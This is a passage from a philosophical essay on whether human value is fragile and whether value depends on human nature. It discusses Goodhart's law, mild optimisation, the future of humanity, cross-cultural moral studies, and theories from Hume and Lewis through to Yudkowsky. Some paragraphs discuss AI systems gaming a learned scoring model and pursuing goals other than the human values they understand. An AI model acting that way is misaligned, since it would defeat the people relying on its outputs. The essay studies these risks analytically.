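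The milder one is "regressional". *New paper* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, uses basketball as an example. Height helps, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not be as good as the best player, who is only 6′3″. A coach who uses height alone as a proxy for ability will get worse players than their heights suggest, but still better players than a coach who picks at random.

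"Extremal" Goodhart is more serious. It occurs when optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which people have seen the proxy work. Suppose the value of company to a person is h(16 − h), where h is the number of her sixteen waking hours that she spends with others. A researcher who studies only lonely people, who have zero to four hours of company a day, will find values of 0, 15, 28, 39 and 48. Over this range the correlation between hours and value is 0.995, so "more company" looks like a nearly perfect description of what is good for people. An adviser who can add an hour or two will help people by following it. But value peaks at eight hours, and an optimiser that controls the whole day will fill all sixteen, which brings the value back to zero.

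In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument for fragility as follows. A proxy may agree with true value over a limited range of options, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger range, and the agreement breaks down over most of it. The option that scores highest on the proxy is then probably no better than a random one, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it needs a fuller account of when and why the agreement breaks down.

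Optimising a proxy loses little value if the proxy is close to the true value for every available option. Suppose the proxy P is always within some small amount ε of the true value V. Let a be the option that the proxy ranks highest and b the option that is really best. Then V(a) ≥ P(a) − ε ≥ P(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε, so the optimiser loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches. A description of value is therefore a serious danger only if it is badly wrong about some option that the optimiser can reach. That can happen even if the description differs from the right one by only a few words or gets all the familiar cases right.

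How bad the errors are among the highest-scoring options depends partly on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, as people's heights roughly do, enormous errors are extremely rare and Goodhart's law is weak. If they follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, then among the top options, those with higher scores tend to have lower true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes the case where the goal has the heavier tail and optimising the measure remains useful.

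Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the simplifying assumption that the measure's errors are independent of the goal. They find the same kind of effect without it when the goal and the errors both have light tails. When the goal has a light tail and the errors have a heavy one, they give an example in which pushing the measure too far does harm. Based on these results, fragility depends on the tails of the goal and the errors, but nobody has measured these for human values.

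### Learned descriptions and the process that uses them

In 2019 the AI researcher Katja Grace objected that the usual examples of fragility involve the kind of mistake people make when they write descriptions by hand. Leaving consciousness out of a description of value is like leaving nostrils out of a description of a face. A machine-learning system trained on many faces learns an imperfect concept of a face, but what it generates usually looks very much like one. Grace guessed that learned values would be imperfect in a similar way. A future built on them might still be a utopia, though perhaps not the best one people could have imagined.

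She also doubted that early mistakes would be permanent. Law and social pressure already keep corporations and political processes roughly in check, even though their goals differ from most people's. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct errors faster than the errors do damage.

The comparison with faces is weak because producing a typical face is different from finding the most face-like image possible. People who search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network often get something like a noisy optical illusion. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, while optimising too hard leads away from what is typical. Grace's objection therefore applies more strongly to a machine that imitates good outcomes than to one that maximises a learned score.

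Alex Turner, another AI researcher, replied that Grace and the people who responded to her were debating an incomplete claim. He treats fragility as a measure of how much the desirability of the outcome changes when one alters the goals of whoever is shaping it. This depends on both the alteration and the process that turns goals into outcomes. A maximiser with a flawed goal might be disastrous where a milder optimiser with the same goal would do little harm. A quantiliser, one kind of mild optimiser, chooses at random from the better-scoring portion of ordinary actions instead of seeking the best one. In the example about company, it would copy the most sociable of the lonely people and arrange about four hours a day. That scores 48 of the 64 available points, while the maximiser scores none.

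Turner also identified a gap in Yudkowsky's original claim. If nobody steers the future by human values, then nobody will have optimised it for those values, but it need not be nearly worthless. That conclusion needs another premise, for example that a decent world takes resources which most other goals would use differently. This premise is plausible for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, but less so for one that wants a single paperclip and then stops.

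John Wentworth, who took part in the same debate, thought one could leave the process out by specifying which differences between goals count as small. Two goals that seem close in human terms may be far apart in a machine's terms. The 2ε result partly supports him, because it identifies a sense of "close" in which value is not fragile even under the strongest optimisation. But nobody knows how to check that a machine's description of human values is close to the right one in that sense.

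### Fragility between humans

The argument from extremal Goodhart applies to any agent whose values differ slightly from one's own, not only to machines, and Carlsmith worries that this includes other people. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness, are like negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering, in many ways. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians might also disagree with each other over slightly different definitions of the best kind of pleasure. Carlsmith also has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with experience machines. If they would still hold these views on reflection, by Yudkowsky's standards giving them control of the future would be about as bad as giving it to a paperclip maximiser.

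A person's values change a little when she reads a book or falls in love, so someone who took the extreme fragility of value seriously would trust nobody with the future except herself as she is now. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts that conclusion. Carlsmith thinks many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. This may be because people would come to share much the same values on reflection, but he regards that as a substantial empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Or small differences in values may matter less than the argument assumes. Anyone who trusts other humans for the second reason has to explain why it would not also justify trusting a machine whose values are nearly right.

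Fragility can also be one-sided. A person who cares only about preventing suffering would lose nothing if the universe consisted of paperclips, while a paperclip maximiser would lose nearly everything if she were in charge. Fragility is also lower when whoever is in power has some concern for others. If a powerful agent devotes 1% of its resources to what other people want, those whose values follow the square-root formula get 10% of what they would have had with all the resources, and those whose wants are easy to satisfy may get nearly everything they want.

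### Near-best futures as a narrow target

The arguments for fragility so far rely on particular accounts of what is valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best that humanity could achieve. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. A future has half that value if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. This measure assumes that moral views rank gambles consistently, but some do not.

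Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with a future that sounds close to ideal, in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, at peace and with little animal suffering. It could still go badly wrong on one moral view or another. Its inhabitants might own conscious digital beings as property. They might fill other star systems with machines that feel bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, which would waste almost all the potential value if those things matter in themselves. If only experience matters, though, filling the same systems with rich human lives could be the wasteful choice. They conclude that often no option is safe on every reasonable view.

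To show how a single flaw could remove so much value, they treat the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Their figures fit a model with five factors. The average future then has a value of about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that, or 0.24. The earlier example used the same product, but there a careless optimiser determined the factors instead of chance. If value were instead the average of the factors' square roots, the average future would score 0.67.

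The result also depends on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to get one moral question right may well be more likely to get the others right. If all five factors rose and fell together perfectly, the average value would be 0.17 instead of 0.03. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. This is hard to fix within the model, because multiplying two negative factors gives a positive number, so a future with two catastrophes could be scored as good.

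Besides using the product model, Moorhouse and MacAskill classify moral views as "easygoing" if they count many likely futures as mostly great, and "fussy" if they count few. If value rises in proportion to resources, an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A mostly great future would also require devoting nearly all those resources to the very best uses, which Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to be far better than most others.

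An upper limit on value does not necessarily help. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution is probably so small that its value still rises almost in proportion to the resources used. If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and good and bad things count separately, a tiny proportion of bad things can cancel half of the achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only one kind of view that is clearly easygoing, which subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. It has the odd consequence that a tiny change in the balance can turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one.

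Being fussy about scale is different from being fragile in Yudkowsky's sense. The sum of square roots keeps 89% of the value when one good in five is missing, but under the same formula a civilisation with one galaxy out of 20 billion achieves only about one part in 141,000 of the possible value. A contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a world with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be barren, since its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed anything achieved so far. Yudkowsky predicts a future whose loss we would not mourn, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that a future could miss almost all achievable value and still be wonderful.

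They acknowledge that their conclusion has a counterintuitive consequence. A 60% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than many futures that seem wonderful, even if those were guaranteed. Someone who would refuse that gamble has some reason to doubt that the best futures are so much better than the rest. Near-best futures could also be likely even if they are a small share of the possible ones. The companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

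### What language models have learned

Large language models give Grace's objection more support than it had in 2019. A comment on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* argues that these models already have a very good understanding of human values as people express them in language. It adds that training with human or AI feedback makes their answers fit those values reasonably well, even in cases that are very unlikely to have appeared in training. This isn't evidence against the claim that human values are complex, because the models learned from human writing. But it does suggest that a learned description of human values is unlikely to omit friendship or boredom altogether.

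But a system can represent human values without pursuing them. A fraudster needs to understand what her victims care about, and a paperclip maximiser surrounded by humans would find the same knowledge useful. A model's answers to moral questions mainly show which values it represents. Its behaviour is better evidence of which values it pursues, but only in the range of situations where people have observed it.

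Researchers disagree about whether good conduct will extend beyond that range. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards in training. In the later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith takes some comfort from the success of current systems, including their ability to cope with unfamiliar inputs. If strange drives already produce that much safe behaviour, safety may not require human-like ones. He grants that strange drives make a system's behaviour in new cases harder to predict.

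There is little evidence about the extreme optimisation that the fragility argument concerns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examines what happens when one model is optimised against another that has learned to score its answers. It describes how a scoring model might learn to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. This might do little harm when the model is scoring ordinary answers, but optimising against it would produce longer answers that are no better. The paper cautions against extrapolating its results to systems that can deliberately manipulate the scorer. A more direct test of fragility would optimise hard against a model's learned idea of a good life and then ask people whether they would want to live the resulting life.

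## The ways in which value could depend on human nature

In arguments about fragility, the standard for judging a future is what humans value. Whether there is any other standard depends on how value is related to human nature, and the claim that value "depends on humans" can mean at least four things.

- Origin: human history, including evolution and culture, explains why we hold the values we do.
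- Content: what is good or right in a particular case depends on human needs and interests.
- Truth: human attitudes make claims about value true.
- Motivation: what is valuable moves only humans, or creatures very like them, to act.

Only the claim about truth contradicts moral realism. Almost everyone accepts some version of the claim about origin. The claim about content is also modest. Solitary confinement is cruel to humans because humans need company, but an octopus might prefer it. A single principle against making creatures miserable could cover both cases, and could be true whatever anyone thought of it. The claim about motivation is about psychology, and a paperclip maximiser's indifference to cruelty doesn't settle whether cruelty is wrong.

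Even if human evolution explains why we hold our moral beliefs, it does not follow that their truth depends on human nature. Natural selection presumably favoured a sense of number because it was useful. A forager who saw three hyenas enter a thicket and two come out was safer if she realised that one was still inside. Human history explains why we believe that three minus two is one, but this would be true even if humans had never existed. One might reply that the belief about hyenas helped because it was true, whereas a belief in duties to one's children would have helped whether or not it was true. That difference may affect whether we should trust our moral beliefs, which is the issue in Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma" for realists, but it does not show that our attitudes make those beliefs true.

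### Hume and Lewis

The best-known argument for the claim about truth comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder. Hume thought you would find motives, passions and other facts, but would not find the vice until you noticed your own disapproval. He compared virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which many philosophers of his time took to be perceptions in the mind rather than qualities of objects.

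Hume thought that moral judgement requires a steady and general point of view, not just whatever a person happens to feel. From this point of view, people can admire an enemy's courage even though it endangers them. Someone who calls a rival vicious out of envy has therefore made a mistake. Hume could expect people to agree from this point of view because he believed that nature had made the underlying sentiment universal among humans. Scholars still disagree about whether he meant that moral judgements express sentiments or that they describe what would arouse them.

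The American philosopher David Lewis developed the second idea into a definition. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) proposes that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Lewis held that valuing something means desiring to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning that we grasp vividly what it would be like. "We" refers to the speaker and people with similar dispositions.

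This theory reduces facts about value to facts about psychology, but it allows that people can be wrong about what is valuable. A person who has always wanted fame may be wrong to think it a value, because he has never properly imagined living with it. The theory also conceptually connects value to motivation, since the people whose dispositions determine what is valuable would want to want it. It does not try to cover all of ethics. In the same symposium, Michael Smith (1989) gave a dispositional theory of rightness and noted that it did not compete with Lewis's account of values in general.

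### The pill that makes people approve of murder

Suppose a pill made everyone approve of murder, even after reflecting on it calmly and imagining it in full. If human approval under ideal conditions makes things good, the pill would apparently make murder good. But most people would say the pill had given everyone terrible values.

A defender might exclude the pill by requiring ideal conditions to be free of distorting drugs. But a drug that cured someone of murderous rage would surely improve his judgement. To call one drug a distortion and the other a cure, we seem to need a standard of good judgement that does not come from the dispositions of the people who take them.

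Rigidification is a more promising answer. People fixed the reference of "water" by pointing to the liquid in their rivers, which turned out to be H2O. If the rivers had contained a different liquid, it would not have been water, even if it looked and tasted the same. Similarly, we might fix the reference of "good" by our actual attitudes and keep using those attitudes to describe people who lack them. Murder among the pill-takers is then bad because we, as we actually are, would not value it. The definition must also specify a time, because if everyone took the pill tomorrow, humanity's actual attitudes would include approval of murder.

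The table compares a rigidified theory with a simple one, on which murder is good in a population if that population would approve of it.

| Who is speaking | Murder among whom | Simple theory | Rigidified theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Us | Us | Bad | Bad |
| Us | Pill-takers | Good | Bad |
| Pill-takers | Us | Bad | Good |
| Pill-takers | Pill-takers | Good | Good |

The rigidified theory makes the verdict depend on who is speaking, whereas the simple theory makes it depend on who is being judged. This lets us condemn the pill-takers, but they can say just as truly that murder is good. Critics complain that rigidification only relabels the relativity.

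Lewis had the same doubt. He thought the device made the worry harder to express without removing it. He suggested that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze while fixing the reference of "value" exactly as we do now, and that we would then have said something true in calling them values. He denied that his theory quite implies that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different, but admitted that it comes "too close for comfort".

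Rigidification answers the practical version of the worry. Someone offered the pill has to decide using her current values, and by those values she should refuse it because of the murders that would follow. But many people also think that the pill-takers would be mistaken about murder. On the rigidified theory they would not be, because they would use "good" for a different property, just as two people on the telephone can both be right when one says it is raining "here" and the other says it is not. Yudkowsky's account of "right", which he illustrates with an imaginary species devoted to sorting pebbles, faces the same objection.

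The comparison with water raises a further difficulty. Humans settled which liquid "water" refers to, but water itself does not depend on humans. Similarly, if our attitudes merely pick out a property, such as contributing to people's welfare, then whether something has that property may not depend on our attitudes. Human nature would then explain what a word means, but not what makes claims about value true. A theorist who thinks it explains both must say that our attitudes do more than fix reference, and then faces the problem of the pill again.

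### Goodness and the human life form

Philippa Foot, Michael Thompson and Rosalind Hursthouse, who drew on Aristotle, developed an account on which value depends on human life but not on human approval. Thompson started from sentences like those in nature documentaries, such as "The bobcat breeds in spring". Such sentences describe how a kind of creature lives, which Thompson called its life form, rather than what most of its members do. "The mayfly breeds before it dies" is true even though most mayflies die before they can breed. These sentences also supply a standard for judging individual members of the kind.

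In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot applied this standard to conduct. An oak with shallow roots is defective, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt. Humans depend on cooperation and trust, so a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him has a defect in his will. Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), listed four ends by which we evaluate social animals: individual survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. A virtue is a trait that serves such ends in a human life.

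This account gives a good answer to the pill case. If everyone came to approve of murder, everyone would be defective, just as every oak in a forest could have diseased roots. Approving of murder could stop being a defect only if the human life form itself changed.

Traits that are natural but bad pose a harder problem. Humans have long avenged their relatives and attacked outsiders, and these habits may have helped some groups to survive. If these habits belong to the human life form, someone too gentle for revenge would be defective. Foot would reply that goodness in a species is not whatever evolution favoured, and that human good differs from the good of plants and animals. She held, for example, that an inability to have children is a defect but that choosing not to have them need not be. Hursthouse added that the characteristic human way of living is a rational one, meaning any way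 we can rightly see as good.

That reply rules out revenge only if we already know that revenge is not good. Practical reasoning then seems to determine most of what counts as good, while human nature supplies information about what people need. John McDowell illustrated the problem by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf could understand that wolves need to hunt in packs and still ask why it should join in. A neo-Aristotelian may say that humans always reason from within human life, and so have no neutral standpoint from which to ask McDowell's question. This may be true, but it explains why we reason from human concerns without showing that those concerns are the right ones.

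The difficulty is greater for rational creatures of other kinds. If the natural way of life of some intelligent predators included eating the young of their rivals, a predator that did so would be a good specimen of its kind. On Foot's account, we can say that humans have excellent reasons to stop it, but apparently not that it acts wrongly. A neo-Aristotelian could reply that the predators, being rational, have some reason to spare the young, but that reason would then depend on their rationality rather than their species.

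Immanuel Kant took that view. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that a moral law such as the prohibition on lying binds all rational beings, and that nobody could derive it from the peculiarities of human nature. He could still accept that the content of some duties depends on human nature, since his argument for a duty to help others relies on the fact that humans sometimes need help. He also thought that "ought" applies only to beings like us, whose inclinations can conflict with reason, because a perfectly rational will would follow the law without a command.

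Kant's view treats the intelligent predators the way most people would want, but it requires reason alone to commit an agent to morality. A paperclip maximiser that reasons flawlessly about means does not appear to be committed to morality. Kantian constructivists try to show that it is, and Humean constructivists think this attempt fails.

### Darwin's bees and other minds

Charles Darwin thought, as he explained in *The Descent of Man*, that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. He argued that social instincts are always present, whereas a desire such as hunger is brief and hard to recall once satisfied. An animal able to remember its past actions would therefore feel dissatisfied whenever it had followed a brief impulse instead of a lasting instinct. Language would then let the community state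 what it wanted from each member, and habit would strengthen obedience.

But Darwin did not expect every such animal to have the same conscience. If people were raised under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

The Darwin Correspondence Project records that the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making the brutal behaviour of bees moral. She predicted that general acceptance of his theory would mean the end of human virtue. Darwin answered that the bees' instincts serve the good of their community, and hoped that few people's belief in virtue was so weak. Sidgwick objected that "a superior bee" would look for a milder solution to the hive's population problem. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies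 had dealt with theirs by killing infant girls.

The example gives good reason to think that conscience depends on history and that different creatures might have different consciences, but it does not show that the bees would be right. Darwin moves quickly from the bee's feeling that it should have followed one impulse to saying that one course "would have been right and the other wrong". Sidgwick assumes in his reply that better reasoning would lead the bee away from its instincts, as we would expect if any rational mind could discover moral truths. Darwin's reply about infanticide shows only that humans had not reasoned their way to a milder solution, and they might have missed one that existed.

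The philosophical theories have different implications for the bees. Foot's theory seems to imply that a worker is right to kill her brothers when the hive needs it. Kant's theory forbids the killing, at least if the brothers are rational too. On the rigidified version of Lewis's theory, humans can truly say that the killing is not a value and the bees can truly say that it is.

In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky guessed how much evolved aliens would have in common with us. He gave a high probability to their having something like pleasure and pain, because simple learning from rewards evolves more easily than planning by consequences. He gave a medium probability to their having a human kind of boredom, with its desire for a steady trickle of novelty, and a low one to a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximiser that arose from self-improving code or a programming mistake,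 he rated the probability of pleasure and pain as medium and the other two as low.

These are informal guesses that nobody can test without an alien species to study. But they show that some of our values may depend on traits that aren't unique to humans. Most evolved creatures might care about pain, and those that live in groups might have a sense of loyalty, while humour is perhaps unique to us.

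### What people around the world value

If human attitudes make value claims true, it matters how widely humans share those attitudes. The broadest evidence comes from anthropologists' descriptions of other societies. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

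The researchers took 60 societies from a sample designed to represent humanity as widely as possible and collected 3,460 paragraphs about their ethics from 603 sources. Two of the researchers coded every paragraph, and a third coder who did not know the hypothesis checked the relevant ones. They found 962 moral judgements on the seven kinds of behaviour, and 961 were favourable. The exception was a report that the Chuuk of the Pacific admire open theft because it shows that the thief is not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk approve of respecting property.

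In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies, including the original 60. They compiled lists of words associated with each value and used software to count those words in 9,653 paragraphs. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method detected each value.

| Value | 60 societies, coded by hand | The same 60, by software | All 256, by software |
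|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (software also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness in dividing resources | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respect for property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The software detects values in paragraphs that do not express them. Of the paragraphs coded by hand, 138 concerned helping family. The software identified 110 of these but also wrongly flagged 469 others. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates how common most of the values are. They argue that the error is probably similar in the other 196 societies, so that the true figures there resemble the original ones. The low figures in the first column do not show that people elsewhere reject the values, because ethnographers may not have mentioned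 them. The hand coders also counted a division as fairness only if it settled or prevented a dispute, and they left out general praise for sharing.

The score of 961 out of 962 is also less impressive than it looks because the coders treated any mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, and their categories were broad enough to hide disagreement. Taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises both count as reciprocity, so a society that demands revenge and one that demands forgiveness both confirm the theory. Two societies can likewise both respect property but disagree about slavery. Curry and colleagues note that societies with property rights differed considerably over who could own what, and that the things owned included other people.

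In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom questioned whether cooperation covers all of morality. He argued that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of corpses, and condemn punching a stranger in the face. He also mentioned utilitarian friends who give family ties no special moral weight. If Bloom is right, the seven values may be common, but they may not make up all of morality, and not everyone may endorse them all on reflection.

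The study of 60 societies could not measure how people rank values when they conflict. Surveys by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz are more useful for that. In his 1992 study, which Curry and colleagues summarise in a supplement to their paper, 40 samples of about 200 students or teachers each, from 20 countries, rated 56 values as guiding principles in their own lives. In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations. Care for people close to oneself, independence of thought and concern for everyone's welfare usually came near the top, while power, tradition and excitement came near the bottom. Teachers in 56 nations gave a similar ranking. These surveys reach many countries but rely heavily on educated people, and what someone values in her own life may differ from what she thinks morality requires.

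The clearest evidence of variation concerns violence. In figures Curry and colleagues collected from earlier research, vengeance by a victim's kin was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in 38 of them. Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnographer who reported that the Mapuche of South America honoured physical bravery above all and also praised persistence in vengeance. Another reported that the !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting and that their heroes are healers, not fighters. The two peoples disagree about when to kill and whom to admire, though both may value cooperation.

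Even perfect agreement among humans would not show whether value depends on humans. People everywhere enjoy sweet food, which we explain by human biology without supposing that sweetness is good in itself. Everyone who can count also agrees that two and two make four, but we do not conclude from this that arithmetic depends on human biology. A realist can explain shared moral views as the recognition of moral truths, and a follower of Hume can explain them by shared sentiments. On the theory of cooperation, any species facing the same problems might arrive at similar rules, so the rules would be a product of social life and not of human nature in particular. To separate these explanations by observation, we would want to compare several intelligent species that evolved independently, but we know of only one.

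People can disagree about a matter of fact, such as the age of the Earth, so disagreement about values does not settle whether value depends on human nature. It is a more direct problem for dispositional theories, which define value by how "we" would respond. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this the problem of nonconvergence. If people's responses differ, a theorist can say that nothing is a value unless all of us would value it, or allow different values for different groups. Lewis's theory is closer to the second option, because he takes "we" to mean the speaker and people like her. His theory concerns what people would value if they could fully imagine each other's lives. The ethnographers recorded only what the !Kung and the Mapuche already valued, so these two peoples do not yet provide a case of nonconvergence in his sense.

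## Yudkowsky's account of what "right" means

Yudkowsky's theory of rightness resembles the rigidified version of Lewis's theory, because both use our actual attitudes to fix what a moral word refers to. It also combines all three claims about value. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, people who ask what is right are asking about the output of a logical function, a rule that assigns an evaluation to each possible state of the world. The function is very large because it covers everything a person values and every argument that would change her mind. Her present mind determines which function it is.

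Yudkowsky set out his theory in a 2008 essay, *The Meaning of Right*. He describes the function that "right" refers to as a long series of questions, such as whether everyone survived, how many people are happy and whether people control their own lives. Nobody can write down the whole series, because it is too long and people apply it without knowing everything it contains.

The essay also connects rightness with planning. If it is right to stop a train that is about to hit a child, then, other things being equal, it is right to flip the switch that stops the train, pull the string that flips the switch and press the button that pulls the string. Yudkowsky infers that moralities of duty or virtue are only slightly less concerned with consequences than consequentialism is. But Ross could accept every step, since a duty to help the child would imply a duty to press the button. The example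 shows that moral agents have to plan, but they could plan without having something to maximise. The theory leans towards maximising because its function evaluates states of the world, which naturally suggests bringing about the state that scores best. A function that evaluated acts instead would allow for Ross's duties.

### Counting apples

Arbital starts from several things that most people believe about rightness before they do any philosophy. Anyone, or even everyone at once, can be wrong about what is right, and people can learn more about it. A pill that made murder seem right would not make it right. However confused we are about morality, we can be sure that it does not consist solely of making paperclips.

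One could explain these beliefs by supposing that rightness is an extra property attached to some acts, like an invisible tag. Arbital objects that no such tags exist, and that if they did, our brains could not detect them and we would have no obvious reason to care about them. It adds that swapping the tags on a murder and a rescue should not make the murder good. The last objection does not trouble most non-naturalists, who think that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some natural respect, so nobody could swap the tags and leave the acts as they were. The other objections are harder for them to answer.

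Arbital instead compares rightness to number. If there are six apples on a table, no tag on them reads "6", but there are six even if nobody looks, and a person who counts seven has made a mistake. A pill that made her see seven would not change how many there are. The number is the output of the function "count the apples on the table" when the input is the table's physical state. If human history had gone differently, our brains might have computed some other function, but there would still have been six apples.

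*The Meaning of Right* has a similar example. Suppose human brains automatically classified groups of objects by their remainder after division by five. Seventeen stones would look somehow like two stones, and people who knew no arithmetic might mistake this likeness for a basic feature of the physical world. Seventeen divided by five would still leave a remainder of two.

The comparison also explains how facts about a mind could be evidence about rightness without making anything right. A superintelligent machine could tell you how many grains of sand your brain would count on a beach if it could count perfectly. You would then know how many grains there were, even though your brain doesn't affect the number. Arbital claims that, in the same way, learning that you would oppose eating cows after long reflection would be evidence about whether eating cows is right.

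The analogy's weak point is that we can specify counting without mentioning anybody's brain, whereas nobody has a specification of rightness that is independent of the minds that judge it. If two people and a machine count the same apples by different methods and get different totals, we can find out which are wrong. The analogy shows that a judgement made by a brain can have an objective answer, but not that moral judgements have one.

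### Extrapolating a mind

If your friend asks for orange juice and you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, you may bring the lemonade because you expect she would want it if she knew there was no orange juice. Arbital calls this extrapolating her volition. Yudkowsky imagines the person with more knowledge, after considering more arguments, and with better self-understanding and self-control. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. A campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes, and believes he acts out of goodness, might stop if he saw how bitter he was towards people who wear them.

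The extrapolation has to exclude some ways of changing a person's mind, because a rotating spiral that hacked her brain might alter her opinions as effectively as a good argument would. Arbital therefore includes in the function the standards she would endorse for telling valid arguments from mere influences. This is circular, since her present standards decide which changes to those standards count as improvements. Yudkowsky accepts the circle because he thinks the only alternative is to reason from no standards, which would leave a person no better able to reason than a rock. Arbital also concedes that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others. It is also unclear whether the process would have a single result.

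For each person at each moment, "right" names the function that extrapolating her mind at that moment would yield. The theory deals with the murder pill by rigidification, which means that the speaker's actual mind fixes the function. Yudkowsky's "right" is a function R(s) that takes only a situation s, so imagining that he had a different mind does not affect it. He contrasts this with a function R(m, s) that also takes a mind m, where putting in a murderous mind could change the answer.

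In *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* and its comments, Yudkowsky (2008) adds that a judgement can depend on a mind in two ways. Every judgement depends causally on the brain that makes it, just as a calculator's answer to 2 + 3 depends on its transistors. The justification for a choice of ice cream also depends on the chooser's mind. If Yudkowsky came to prefer almonds to walnuts, it would be right for him to order praline instead of rocky road, but coming to prefer murder would not make it right for him to kill.

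Arbital classifies the theory as cognitivist, because moral judgements can be true or false, and as naturalist, because their truth requires no property beyond the reach of science. It is externalist because a powerful mind might understand what is right and not care. Arbital also describes it as "more synthetic reductionist than analytic reductionist". The meaning of "right" links the word to the extrapolation, but nobody could work out the result just by thinking about the word, since that would require detailed knowledge of a mind and far more computing power than anyone has.

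### The pebblesorters

Yudkowsky illustrates the theory with a parable, *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, about a species that cares above all about arranging pebbles in heaps of the correct size. Its members cannot say what makes a heap correct, but readers can work out that the correct sizes are prime numbers.

Early pebblesorters made small heaps of 23 or 29. Then a leader called Biko proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and educated opinion took centuries to turn against him (91 is 7 × 13). Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over whether heaps of 1,957 were correct. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, which persuaded even the losing side (1,957 is 19 × 103). Some cynics, the Heap Relativists, conclude from this disagreement that no heap is really correct or incorrect and that opinions about pebbles merely drift.

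The Heap Relativists are wrong about that, since 91 was never prime. But they are right to warn that an artificial intelligence might build heaps of eight. A machine built to make heaps of 91 could know everything about prime numbers and still make heaps of 91. Most pebblesorters think that any mind clever enough to be dangerous would immediately see that eight is incorrect, and that if Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, it would have rewritten its own goal once it became intelligent enough.

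On Yudkowsky's theory, the pebblesorters' "correct" and the human "right" name different functions. A pebblesorter can agree that torture is wrong in the human sense, just as a human can agree that a heap of 1,957 pebbles is incorrect in the pebblesorters' sense. Neither is mistaken, and neither has any reason of its own to change what it does. Yudkowsky still thinks that humans are better than pebblesorters, in the ordinary sense of "better", because humans care about sentient beings. The pebblesorters would have some other word for the way in which they surpass humans.

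The parable makes human morality look more secure than it may be. Every pebblesorter applies the same standard, and its one-line definition settles any dispute about a heap. Nobody has found such a definition for human morality, and Yudkowsky thinks there isn't one.

### Whether any argument could persuade every mind

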